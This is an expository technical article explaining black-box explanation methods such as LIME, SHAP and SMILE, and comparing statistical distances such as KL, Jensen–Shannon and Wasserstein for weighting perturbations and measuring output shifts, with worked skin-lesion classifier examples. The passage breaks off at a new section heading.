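# Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with Statistical Distances, and Testing Whether the Explanations Are Faithful

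## What a black-box explanation claims

Black-box explanation methods try to identify which parts of an input mattered to a classifier's output, using only the classifier's outputs. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of moles into benign and malignant. Formally, it is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. A large classifier contains millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one photograph was classified as malignant. Explanation methods are meant to show why, usually by scoring each part of the input.

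*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) applies the term "black box" to systems that hide their internal logic from the user. For explanation methods, the term has a narrower sense. It means a model that an investigator can query for outputs without using its internals, such as the learned weights, the intermediate layers and the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input). The investigator can submit any input, including a synthetic image, and read the output probabilities. To study the model, the investigator changes an input, which is called a perturbation, and compares the outputs before and after. Many methods also use a statistical distance, a number measuring how different two probability distributions are. Some use it to measure how far a perturbation has moved the input, and others to measure how far the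 output has moved in response.

Querying a classifier, without inspecting its internals, can show that a feature of the input affects its output. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) took images of 130 skin lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers. They ran a commercial, market-approved neural network on seven versions of the set, one without bars and six with. Without bars, the network correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%; at 0%, the network called every benign mole a melanoma. Its detection of real melanomas did not change significantly. Because the lesions were the same in every version, the bars must have caused the drop.

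### Behaviour, not mechanism

Two classifiers that return the same probabilities for every possible input cannot be told apart by querying them, even if they are built differently. In the same way, two programs can both return the larger of two numbers, one by comparing them and the other by computing $(a+b+|a-b|)/2$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call such models functionally equivalent. They propose an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method (one that divides credit for an output among the input's features) to treat functionally equivalent models identically. Part of their argument is that a network with more parameters than it needs can end up computing the same function with different parameter values, depending on where training started, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on the starting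 point.

Some methods that work backwards through a network's layers violate the axiom. A black-box method always satisfies it when the settings and random draws match, because it gets the same outputs from both models and computes the same scores from them. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states a similar condition for its own method, that the axiom compares two models under the same explanation setup.

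A black-box explanation can be right or wrong about a model's behaviour, meaning which inputs produce which outputs, but it does not describe the mechanism, the steps by which the model produces those outputs. For example, queries can settle whether removing the ruler from an image lowers the probability, but not whether the network detects the ruler before it processes the lesion.

The condition "every possible input" is also stricter than it sounds, because it includes altered inputs such as photographs with grey patches pasted over them. Two classifiers might agree on every real photograph but disagree on the patched ones. A method that queries patched photographs could then explain the two classifiers differently, even though no patient would notice a difference between them.

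### LIME, step by step

Many of these methods derive from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain one prediction at a time. Even a complicated function may be nearly linear close to a single point, so LIME approximates it there with a simple linear model. A model fitted to imitate the black box in this way is called a surrogate.

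1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise: the words of a text, or the "superpixels" of an image, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A mask $z'$, a list of 0s and 1s, records which parts to keep. The original input has a mask of all 1s.
2. Draw many masks at random and turn each into an actual input $z$ by deleting the words, or greying out the superpixels, marked 0.
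3. Query the classifier on each $z$ and record $f(z)$, here the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each perturbed input a weight according to its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. $D$ is a distance, cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts $f(z)$ from the mask, with heavily weighted inputs counting for more.
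6. Read the coefficients. A large positive one means that keeping this part pushes the probability up.

In symbols, with $N$ perturbed inputs $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and their masks $z'_1,\dots,z'_N$, LIME picks the surrogate $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G .$$

$G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, the sum is the loss (the surrogate's weighted squared error), and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In LIME's standard form, $\Omega$ is infinite if the surrogate uses more than $K$ parts and zero otherwise, which caps the explanation's length. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a regression technique that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE* (Aslansefat, Hashemian and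 colleagues, 2023) derives SMILE from LIME, keeping this outline but replacing $D$ with a statistical distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the top-weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, so the explanation had revealed a fault that the held-out accuracy did not show.

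Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two things LIME can miss. If a model calls sepia-toned images "retro", no list of superpixels will express that, because the tone is in all of them. And if the function is highly nonlinear even near $x$, there may be no linear surrogate that fits. To illustrate the second problem, suppose an image has only two parts, a lesion and a ruler, and the weight halves with each part removed.

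| Parts kept | Probability of "malignant" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| lesion and ruler | 0.9 | 1 |
| ruler only | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| lesion only | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| neither | 0.1 | 1/4 |

The best weighted linear fit, with a constant term, gives the ruler a coefficient of about 0.67 and the lesion about 0.27, with a constant of −0.08. These add up to 0.86, so the surrogate differs from the true value of 0.9 even on the original photograph. In this example, the lesion raises the probability only when the ruler is also present, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent that.

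### Shapley values and SHAP

The main alternative to LIME's coefficients is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among players by averaging the difference each one makes on joining, over every order in which they could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies it to predictions under the name SHAP. With $F$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives the score $$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$ These scores and a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, add up exactly to the prediction for $x$, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They add two more properties. A missing feature scores zero, and if the model changes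 so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. They prove that, for a fixed way of removing features, the Shapley values are the only explanation that satisfies all three properties among those that sum per-feature effects. Computing them exactly requires every subset of features, so in practice SHAP approximates them. Kernel SHAP, for instance, replaces the distance-based weights in LIME's regression with a particular set of weights, and a common shortcut fills in the missing features as if they were independent of those kept.

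In the two-part photograph, the starting point is the version with neither part, which scores 0.1. The ruler adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after the lesion, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The lesion adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the ruler, so its Shapley value is 0.2. Adding both values to 0.1 gives 0.9, the score for the full photograph.

### Local and global explanations

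LIME and SHAP both give local explanations, which account for a single prediction. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues set a stricter standard for global interpretability, requiring that a person be able to follow the model's entire logic to all its possible outcomes. Query-only methods provide less than this, typically a ranking of features across a dataset.

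A good local explanation may not hold for other inputs. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, features that matter globally may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa. If a photograph has no ruler in it, LIME cannot grey one out, so rulers will not appear among its coefficients, even if they are the feature that matters most to the classifier across the clinic's whole archive.

### Faithful and plausible

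Rulers in images are a problem for skin-lesion classifiers. Aslansefat and colleagues describe a well-known case, which they credit to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), in which a system often classified images with rulers as malignant because the malignant training examples frequently had a ruler in them. Surgical pen marks mislead classifiers in the same way. The review *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology* traces this to doctors marking the lesions they are about to biopsy, which are mostly the ones they already suspect.

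Now suppose that such a classifier calls a photograph malignant, and an explanation method produces a heat map that highlights the lesion but not the ruler. A dermatologist would probably find the map convincing, since the lesion is where a dermatologist would look. The map is therefore plausible, meaning convincing to people. If the ruler drove the probability, the map is also unfaithful, because it is false of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping these two properties separate and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and trusts the explanation that comes with it. In the clinic, the heat map would reassure a doctor who should have been warned that the classifier relied on the ruler.

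A classifier can also rely on a ruler only partly. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, found only a weak correlation between rulers and diagnosis in ordinary random splits of their data, about 0.14 to 0.16. They then built a harsher test, raising the correlation to 0.35 in the training images and reversing it in the test images, with similar changes for several other artifacts. A conventionally trained network scored 0.58 on this test, where guessing would score 0.5. When they replaced the background of the test images with noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the same kind of network scored above 0.72, so it had learned something about lesions. A heat map that highlighted only the lesion would be partly right about such a network, but it would omit the network's reliance on artifacts. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's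 proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

They define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", which queries alone cannot establish because they reveal only behaviour. They find that some existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption would close the gap between behaviour and reasoning. They leave open whether it is true, but the two ways of finding the larger number suggest that it is not literally true. For query-only methods, the workable meaning of faithfulness is therefore accuracy about the model's behaviour.

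### Why there is usually no answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply the correct answers to check an explanation against, because anyone who already understood how the model decides would not need the explanation. When experts mark the regions that ought to matter, they record how they would decide themselves, so agreement with them measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

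It is also hard to tell from an explanation alone whether it reflects the classifier or the explanation method. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition classifiers, describes a ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of images in a standard dataset. GradCAM++, a heat-map method that uses a network's internals, consistently highlights the ruler because the method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. A highlighted ruler could therefore mean that the classifier relies on rulers or only that the method responds to edges. More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a flawed model from a flawed attribution method, or either of them from artifacts of perturbing the data.

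Even complete knowledge of the function would not give a single answer to "how much did each part matter?" The table above lists everything the invented classifier does with its two parts, but different methods still give different answers. Greying out the ruler lowers the classifier's output by 0.8, and greying out the lesion lowers it by 0.4. LIME's fit gives 0.67 and 0.27, and the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.2. All three pairs are calculated correctly. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, would call each pair a statistic of the function, in the way that a mean and a median are statistics of a dataset. Whether a given statistic is faithful or useful must be established separately. They point out that feature-attribution methods give very different results, so they cannot all be formalising the same intuitive idea of importance.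 The question "what would have to change to get a different prediction?" is better defined, because it specifies what would count as an answer.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests for language models as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

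## Statistical distances and where they enter an explanation

For the two-part photograph, subtraction was enough to compare two outputs because only the probability of "malignant" mattered. When a classifier has more classes, a perturbation can raise some of their probabilities while lowering others. A statistical distance condenses all these changes into one number. Many such distances exist, and Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. Some are metrics in the strict sense: they are zero only between identical distributions, they have the same value in both directions (symmetry), and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third (the triangle inequality). Others fail one or more of these conditions but are still useful.

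Suppose a classifier grades a photograph of a mole as benign, atypical or malignant, with probabilities $p=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ in that order. Greying out the border of the mole changes the output to $q=(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, and greying out only the centre changes it to $r=(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$. Both perturbations take 0.2 away from "benign", but the first adds it to "atypical" and the second adds it to "malignant". The distance used to compare each output with $p$ determines whether the centre counts as more important than the border.

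### Comparing probabilities class by class

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| .$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of classes. It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.2 for both the border and the centre. With only two classes, it is the absolute change in the probability of either one.

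The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, depends on ratios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The ratio $p_i/q_i$ is how many times more likely class $i$ is under $p$ than under $q$, and KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over classes drawn from $p$. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2. Here $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is about 0.097 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(p,r)$ about 0.126, so the centre now counts for more. This is because greying out the centre triples a probability of 0.1, while greying out the border doubles a probability of 0.2, and not because malignancy is worse. If the photograph had started at $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$, the same two shifts in probability would have given 0.126 for the border and 0.097 for the centre.

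KL is not symmetric. In the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ is 0.109 and $\mathrm{KL}(r,p)$ is 0.161. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study which sentences of a supplied text a language model's answer depends on. They warn that swapping the arguments of KL can reverse the ranking of sentences, and that there is no principled reason to prefer either direction.

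KL can also be infinite. This happens when the first distribution's support (the set of outcomes with positive probability) includes a class outside the second's. Suppose that greying out a corner of the photograph gives $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The total variation from $p$ is only 0.1, but the KL divergence is infinite from $p$ to this output and 0.107 in the opposite direction. Replacing the zero with a tiny number makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the number chosen. With a probability of one in a million for "malignant", the divergence is about 1.06, and with one in a billion it is about 1.75, though the two outputs are practically the same. Li and colleagues note that near-zero probabilities are common in language models, where they make KL very noisy.

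The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q) .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, because the average of the two distributions has positive probability wherever either one does. It is also symmetric and at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.693 nats, or one bit), which it reaches when the distributions have no outcome in common. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives symmetry and boundedness among its reasons for using it. For the moles, the divergence is 0.025 for the border, 0.035 for the centre and 0.036 for the corner. The corner scores slightly higher than the centre, although only half as much probability moved, because the divergence still gives a lot of weight, though not unlimited weight, to a small probability that vanishes.

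The Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, after taking the square root of each entry:

$$H(p,q)=\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\bigr)^2\Bigr]^{1/2} .$$

Taking square roots magnifies differences between small probabilities, so the centre again scores higher, 0.265 against 0.226. The distance is symmetric and never exceeds $\sqrt2$. Gibbs and Su warn that some texts rescale it to have a maximum of 1 and others square it, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

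Total variation, KL, the squared Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are all f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_i q_i\, f(p_i/q_i)$ for some convex function $f$. Each adds up one term per class, so renaming or reordering the classes doesn't change the result. This means none of them can reflect that "malignant" is further from "benign" than "atypical" is.

Distances in the same family can still give different results. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with a uniform one over ten outcomes. The first puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but KL is 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second.

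Li and colleagues use this insensitivity as an argument against total variation. In their example, a language model gives three candidate words the probabilities $(0.52, 0.43, 0.05)$. Moving 0.05 from the third word to the second leaves the first word most probable, while moving 0.05 from the first word to the second makes the second most probable. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases. They prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it does worse on these numbers, giving about 0.018 nats for the move that keeps the same top word and 0.0013 for the move that changes it. This is because reducing a small probability to zero changes it by a far larger ratio than subtracting the same amount from a large one. None of these distances depends on which class is most probable, so the size of an output shift does not reliably indicate whether the decision changed.

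### Comparing samples of ordered values

Other distances compare samples of numbers, such as the ages in a dataset or the brightness of pixels. They start from the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which gives the share of a sample at or below each value $x$:

$$\hat F(x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : x_i\le x\} .$$

An empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) is a step function that rises from 0 to 1. Let $\hat F$ and $\hat G$ be the ECDFs of two samples, $\hat H$ the ECDF of the pooled sample, and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the pooled values. *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2025) gives the following four formulas.

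- Kolmogorov–Smirnov is the largest vertical gap between the staircases: $\max_i |\hat F(z_i)-\hat G(z_i)|$.
- Kuiper adds the largest gap with $\hat F$ on top to the largest gap with $\hat G$ on top: $\max_i[\hat F(z_i)-\hat G(z_i)]-\min_i[\hat F(z_i)-\hat G(z_i)]$. This equals the largest difference between the shares of the two samples that fall in any one interval.
- Cramér–von Mises adds up the squared gaps at all the pooled values: $\sum_i[\hat F(z_i)-\hat G(z_i)]^2$.
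- Anderson–Darling adds up the same squared gaps after dividing each by $\hat H(z_i)[1-\hat H(z_i)]$. At the largest pooled value this would be zero divided by zero, so that term drops out.

The divisor in Anderson–Darling is largest in the middle of the data. Dowd (2020) explains in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* that gaps there also vary most by chance, so the division gives relatively more weight to gaps in the tails. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test with Distribution Function Constraints* (2016) presents Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling as members of one family, which integrates the squared gap times a weight. The weight is constant in Cramér–von Mises and grows towards the tails in Anderson–Darling.

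The Wasserstein distance between two samples of numbers is the area between the staircases:

$$W=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|\hat F(x)-\hat G(x)|\,dx .$$

For samples of equal size, sorting both, pairing their values in order, and averaging the differences gives the same number.

An example shows how much these five measures can differ. It compares the sample 4, 5, 6, 7 with a shifted copy, a sample that is more spread out, and one that is spread out very unevenly.

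| Compared with 4, 5, 6, 7 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Kuiper | Cramér–von Mises | Anderson–Darling | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.34 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 4.34 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 4.34 | 45.75 |

The shifted copy and the values 1, 2, 9, 10 are equally far from the original under Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The shifted copy is further away under Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling, and nearer under Kuiper and Wasserstein. Dowd's simulations fit this pattern. With samples of 50, the Kuiper and Wasserstein tests were better than the other three at detecting a change in spread, while Kuiper and Kolmogorov–Smirnov were worse than the others at detecting a shift of the mean. Rolke, using data in two and five dimensions, concludes that no single method is reliably good at detecting every kind of difference.

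Changing 9 and 10 to 90 and 100 affects only the Wasserstein distance, because the other four depend only on the order of the pooled values. Recording a lesion's width in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten, so features measured in different units need rescaling before their distances can be added or compared.

ECDFs are less practical when there are many features. According to *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests are very popular in one dimension but less used in higher dimensions, mostly because a many-dimensional ECDF is hard to estimate from data. Computing a distance for each feature separately is easier, but it misses changes in how the features vary together. Some of Rolke's simulations use pairs of datasets in which each variable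 has the same distribution and only the relation between the variables differs, which no one-variable test can detect. Similarly, scrambling an image's pixels does not change the ECDF of their values.

These methods also need ordered values. Dowd notes that such a test cannot handle categorical data, and a classifier's classes are often categorical. One could still compute an ECDF over the classes in an arbitrary order, but the result might then depend on that order.

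### Wasserstein distance and the cost of a move

The Wasserstein distance extends beyond the number line if someone supplies a cost $c_{ij}$ for moving one unit of probability from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest way to turn $p$ into $q$:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij} .$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, whose entry $\pi_{ij}\ge 0$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$. The amounts leaving each $i$ add up to $p_i$, and the amounts arriving at each $j$ add up to $q_j$. When the outcomes are numbers and the cost is the distance between them, the formula again gives the area between the staircases.

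For the moles, we can number the grades 0, 1 and 2 and measure how far probability moves by the number of steps between grades. Turning $p$ into $q$ moves 0.2 of the probability by one step, so the distance is 0.2. Turning $p$ into $r$ moves 0.2 by two steps, so the distance is 0.4. The centre now counts for twice as much as the border because "malignant" is further from "benign" than "atypical" is.

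That reason depends on how the classes are numbered, which a person chose. If the order were benign, malignant, atypical, the two distances would swap, to 0.4 for the border and 0.2 for the centre. For classes with no natural order, such as a mole, a wart and a cyst, the neutral choice is to set every pair 1 apart. Both distances are then 0.2, the same as total variation.

This holds in general. Gibbs and Su prove that, for a finite set of outcomes, the Wasserstein distance lies between the smallest cost times the total variation and the largest cost times the total variation:

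$$c_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\; W(p,q)\;\le\; c_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q) .$$

When every cost is 1, the two bounds coincide and Wasserstein distance equals total variation, because total variation is the amount of probability that has to move and each unit moved adds 1 to the total cost. A method that uses Wasserstein distance on unordered class labels with these equal costs therefore gains nothing from the more elaborate definition.

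Treating the three probabilities as a sample of three numbers can also give the wrong Wasserstein distance. The sorted values of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$ are identical, so this calculation gives zero, although the most probable class has changed from benign to malignant.

When outcomes have meaningful distances between them, Wasserstein distance can capture differences that the class-by-class measures miss. If all the probability sits at 0 in one distribution and at 0.001 in another, total variation is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. In *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, Hill, Bone and colleagues (2024) replace each explanation score in a synthetic set with its absolute value, which changes how far apart the scores are. Total variation from a uniform baseline stays at 0.71 and KL becomes undefined, whereas a Wasserstein distance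 from the baseline rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

A sensible cost may be hard to find. Li and colleagues argue that there is no natural cost for a language model's vocabulary, which in one of their models has about 152,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). A cost based on spelling would put "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon". A cost based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar use near each other, requires choosing an embedding, and a fixed list doesn't change when a word's meaning changes with context. Each of these choices can change the order in which an explanation ranks its results.

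The table collects the properties that matter when choosing among these measures.

| Distance | Symmetric? | Upper limit | Extra structure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | yes | 1 | none |
| Kullback–Leibler | no | none; infinite if the second distribution lacks an outcome of the first | none |
| Jensen–Shannon | yes | $\ln 2$ | none |
| Hellinger | yes | $\sqrt2$ | none |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper | yes | 1 | an order |
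| Cramér–von Mises, Anderson–Darling | yes | finite, but grows with sample size | an order |
| Wasserstein | yes, if the costs are | the largest cost | a cost between outcomes |

### Five places for a distance

A statistical distance compares two distributions, and explanation methods differ in which two they choose. A distance can enter an explanation in five main places.

1. Weighting perturbed inputs. The distance runs from the original input to a perturbed one, and determines how much the perturbed input counts in fitting the surrogate. SMILE uses distances this way, as does *Geo-SMILE* (2026), its adaptation to geographical data.
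2. Measuring the output shift. The distance runs from the model's output before a perturbation to its output afterwards, and a large value suggests that the altered part mattered. Li and colleagues delete one sentence at a time from a language model's source text. Liu and colleagues remove everything that came from one source, such as the user.
3. Fitting the surrogate. The distance runs from the black box's prediction to the surrogate's prediction for the same perturbed input, and the fitting procedure makes it as small as possible.
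4. Limiting a change to the dataset. The distance runs from the original dataset to an altered one, for instance one with a higher average age, and keeps the alteration as small as possible. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018) does this with KL, and *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) does it with Wasserstein distance.
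5. Measuring how varied a set of explanations is. The distance runs from the explanations that a method gives across a dataset to a reference distribution. Hill and colleagues use an even spread of explanations as the reference.

Fitting a surrogate with a statistical distance changes which errors matter. LIME minimises squared error, which penalises a surrogate equally for predicting 0.51 when the black box returns 0.50 and for predicting 0.001 when it returns 0.011. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats in the first case and 0.016 in the second, about eighty times as large. Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, replaces LIME's squared error with KL in a method called KL-LIME. This lets the same method handle other kinds of prediction, such as counts, and the remaining divergence measures how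 much the surrogate fails to capture. To turn this into a score, Peltola divides it by the divergence of a model that uses no features and subtracts the result from 1. For a network that misclassified a handwritten 8 as a 3, the score levelled off at around 0.85 as the surrogate used more pixels, so a linear surrogate could not reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly even near that one image. The importance of each pixel still comes from the surrogate's coefficients, since the divergence measures only how closely the surrogate matches the network.

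The distance used to limit a change to the dataset also determines what kinds of change are possible. The KL divergence from the altered dataset to the original is infinite if the altered one contains any record that the original lacks. A method that keeps this divergence finite can therefore only reweight existing records, for instance by counting older patients more heavily. A Wasserstein limit allows the values in the records to change, for instance by making each patient a little older.

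Two papers that use the same distance may be explaining different things. Wasserstein distance can set the weights in a local surrogate, measure how far an output has moved, limit how much a whole dataset is changed, or describe how varied a collection of explanations is. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) extends SMILE to language models by deleting or altering words in a prompt, and it uses Wasserstein distance twice. The distance between the original and altered prompts sets the weights, so replacing it changes which alterations count most in the fit. The distance between the two responses is the output shift that the surrogate has to predict, so replacing it changes the quantity being explained.

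Explaining a distance is a different task. BIFOLD's *Wasserstein distances made explainable* (2026) describes a way to trace the Wasserstein distance between two datasets back to individual data points and features. Explaining classifiers that work by distance is another task. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for models such as k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the majority class of its closest training examples.

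## Local explanations that use a distance to weight perturbed inputs

LIME weights each perturbed input by its distance from the original input. SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations) uses a statistical distance instead. A statistical distance compares two distributions, but each input is a single point, so SMILE draws random samples around each point and compares the sets of samples. Aslansefat and colleagues designed SMILE to make explanations more consistent from run to run and less sensitive to sharp jumps in the classifier's output near the input.

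The clouds change LIME's weights. They also change the predictions that the surrogate is fitted to, because SMILE averages the classifier's output over each cloud. For tables of numbers, the change in predictions matters more, although it does not involve statistical distances.

### SMILE, step by step

For an input $x$ whose features are numbers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw $N$ perturbed inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$, with variance $\sigma_1^2$.
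2. Around each $x_i$, draw a cloud of $M$ further points $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iM}$ from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_2^2$, which is typically smaller than $\sigma_1^2$. Draw a similar cloud around $x$ itself.
3. Query the classifier on the points in each cloud and average the results: $y_i=\frac1M\sum_j f(x_{ij})$.
4. Use the ECDFs to compute the distance $D_i$ between the cloud around $x$ and the cloud around $x_i$.
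5. Convert the distance to a weight with LIME's formula, $w_i=\exp(-D_i^2/\sigma^2)$.
6. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts $y_i$ from $x_i$, with heavily weighted clouds counting for more, and read its coefficients.

Aslansefat and colleagues mostly use the Wasserstein distance in step 4, but they also try the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling distances. SMILE is available as a Python package, and PyPI's *X-Why* page lists version 0.0.6, from September 2026.

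Like LIME, the version for images masks superpixels at random and queries the classifier once on each masked image, without using clouds. It then computes an ECDF distance between the original image and each masked image, fits the weighted linear surrogate to the masks, and displays the superpixels with the highest coefficients. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* that LIME's own software uses the cosine distance between the mask and a list of 1s, although the original LIME paper gives Euclidean distance for images. The software therefore never compares the images themselves.

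### Inputs or outputs?

Descriptions of SMILE differ on what the distance compares. Aslansefat and colleagues write in their text that it compares samples around the original input with samples around a perturbed one. In their list of steps, however, it compares the results of the first two steps, the second of which produces predictions. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, first describes SMILE as measuring shifts in the model's output distribution, and a page or so later as comparing distributions of input data.

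Other sources separate the statistical distance from the model's response. In the slide presentation *From Machine Learning to Generative AI*, the distance determines the weight, and the average prediction is the value to be fitted. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, also use the distance only for weighting and measure the model's response separately. *Geo-SMILE* makes the separation most explicit by specifying that the distributions are those of the inputs, not the predictions.

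Only a distance between inputs makes sense for weighting, because a distance between outputs would give the least weight to the perturbations that changed the output most. In the two-part photograph from the first section, greying out the ruler lowers the probability of "malignant" from 0.9 to 0.1, and greying out the lesion lowers it to 0.5. Using these drops as distances, with $\sigma=0.5$, gives the photograph without the ruler a weight of 0.08 and the one without the lesion a weight of 0.53. The query that best shows the classifier's reliance on the ruler would then barely affect the surrogate. A distance between outputs is more useful as the quantity to be fitted, which is how gSMILE uses it. Dehghani's first description matches gSMILE better than SMILE.

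### Why the weights are nearly LIME's

Suppose there is only one feature, and two clouds have the same shape but their centres are $d$ apart. When we pair their points in order, every pair differs by exactly $d$, so the Wasserstein distance is $d$ and the weight becomes

$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-x)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is LIME's weight with ordinary distance. Drawing the clouds has made no difference.

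Real clouds are random samples, so their shapes differ slightly and the match is only approximate. With 10 points in each cloud, two clouds drawn around the same centre are about half a standard deviation apart on average. Larger clouds reduce this error. The distance is computed without querying the classifier, so it gives the surrogate no information about the classifier.

With several features, the result depends on how the distances are combined. Aslansefat and colleagues suggest computing the Wasserstein distance for each feature separately, and both *Geo-SMILE* and the point-cloud version of SMILE add up these distances. If a perturbed input differs from the original by 3 on one feature and by 4 on another, the sum is 7, whereas the Euclidean distance is 5. Summing therefore gives less weight than LIME does to inputs that differ on several features. This may be useful, but LIME could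 do the same without clouds by adding up the absolute differences between the two inputs.

### Averaging smooths the classifier

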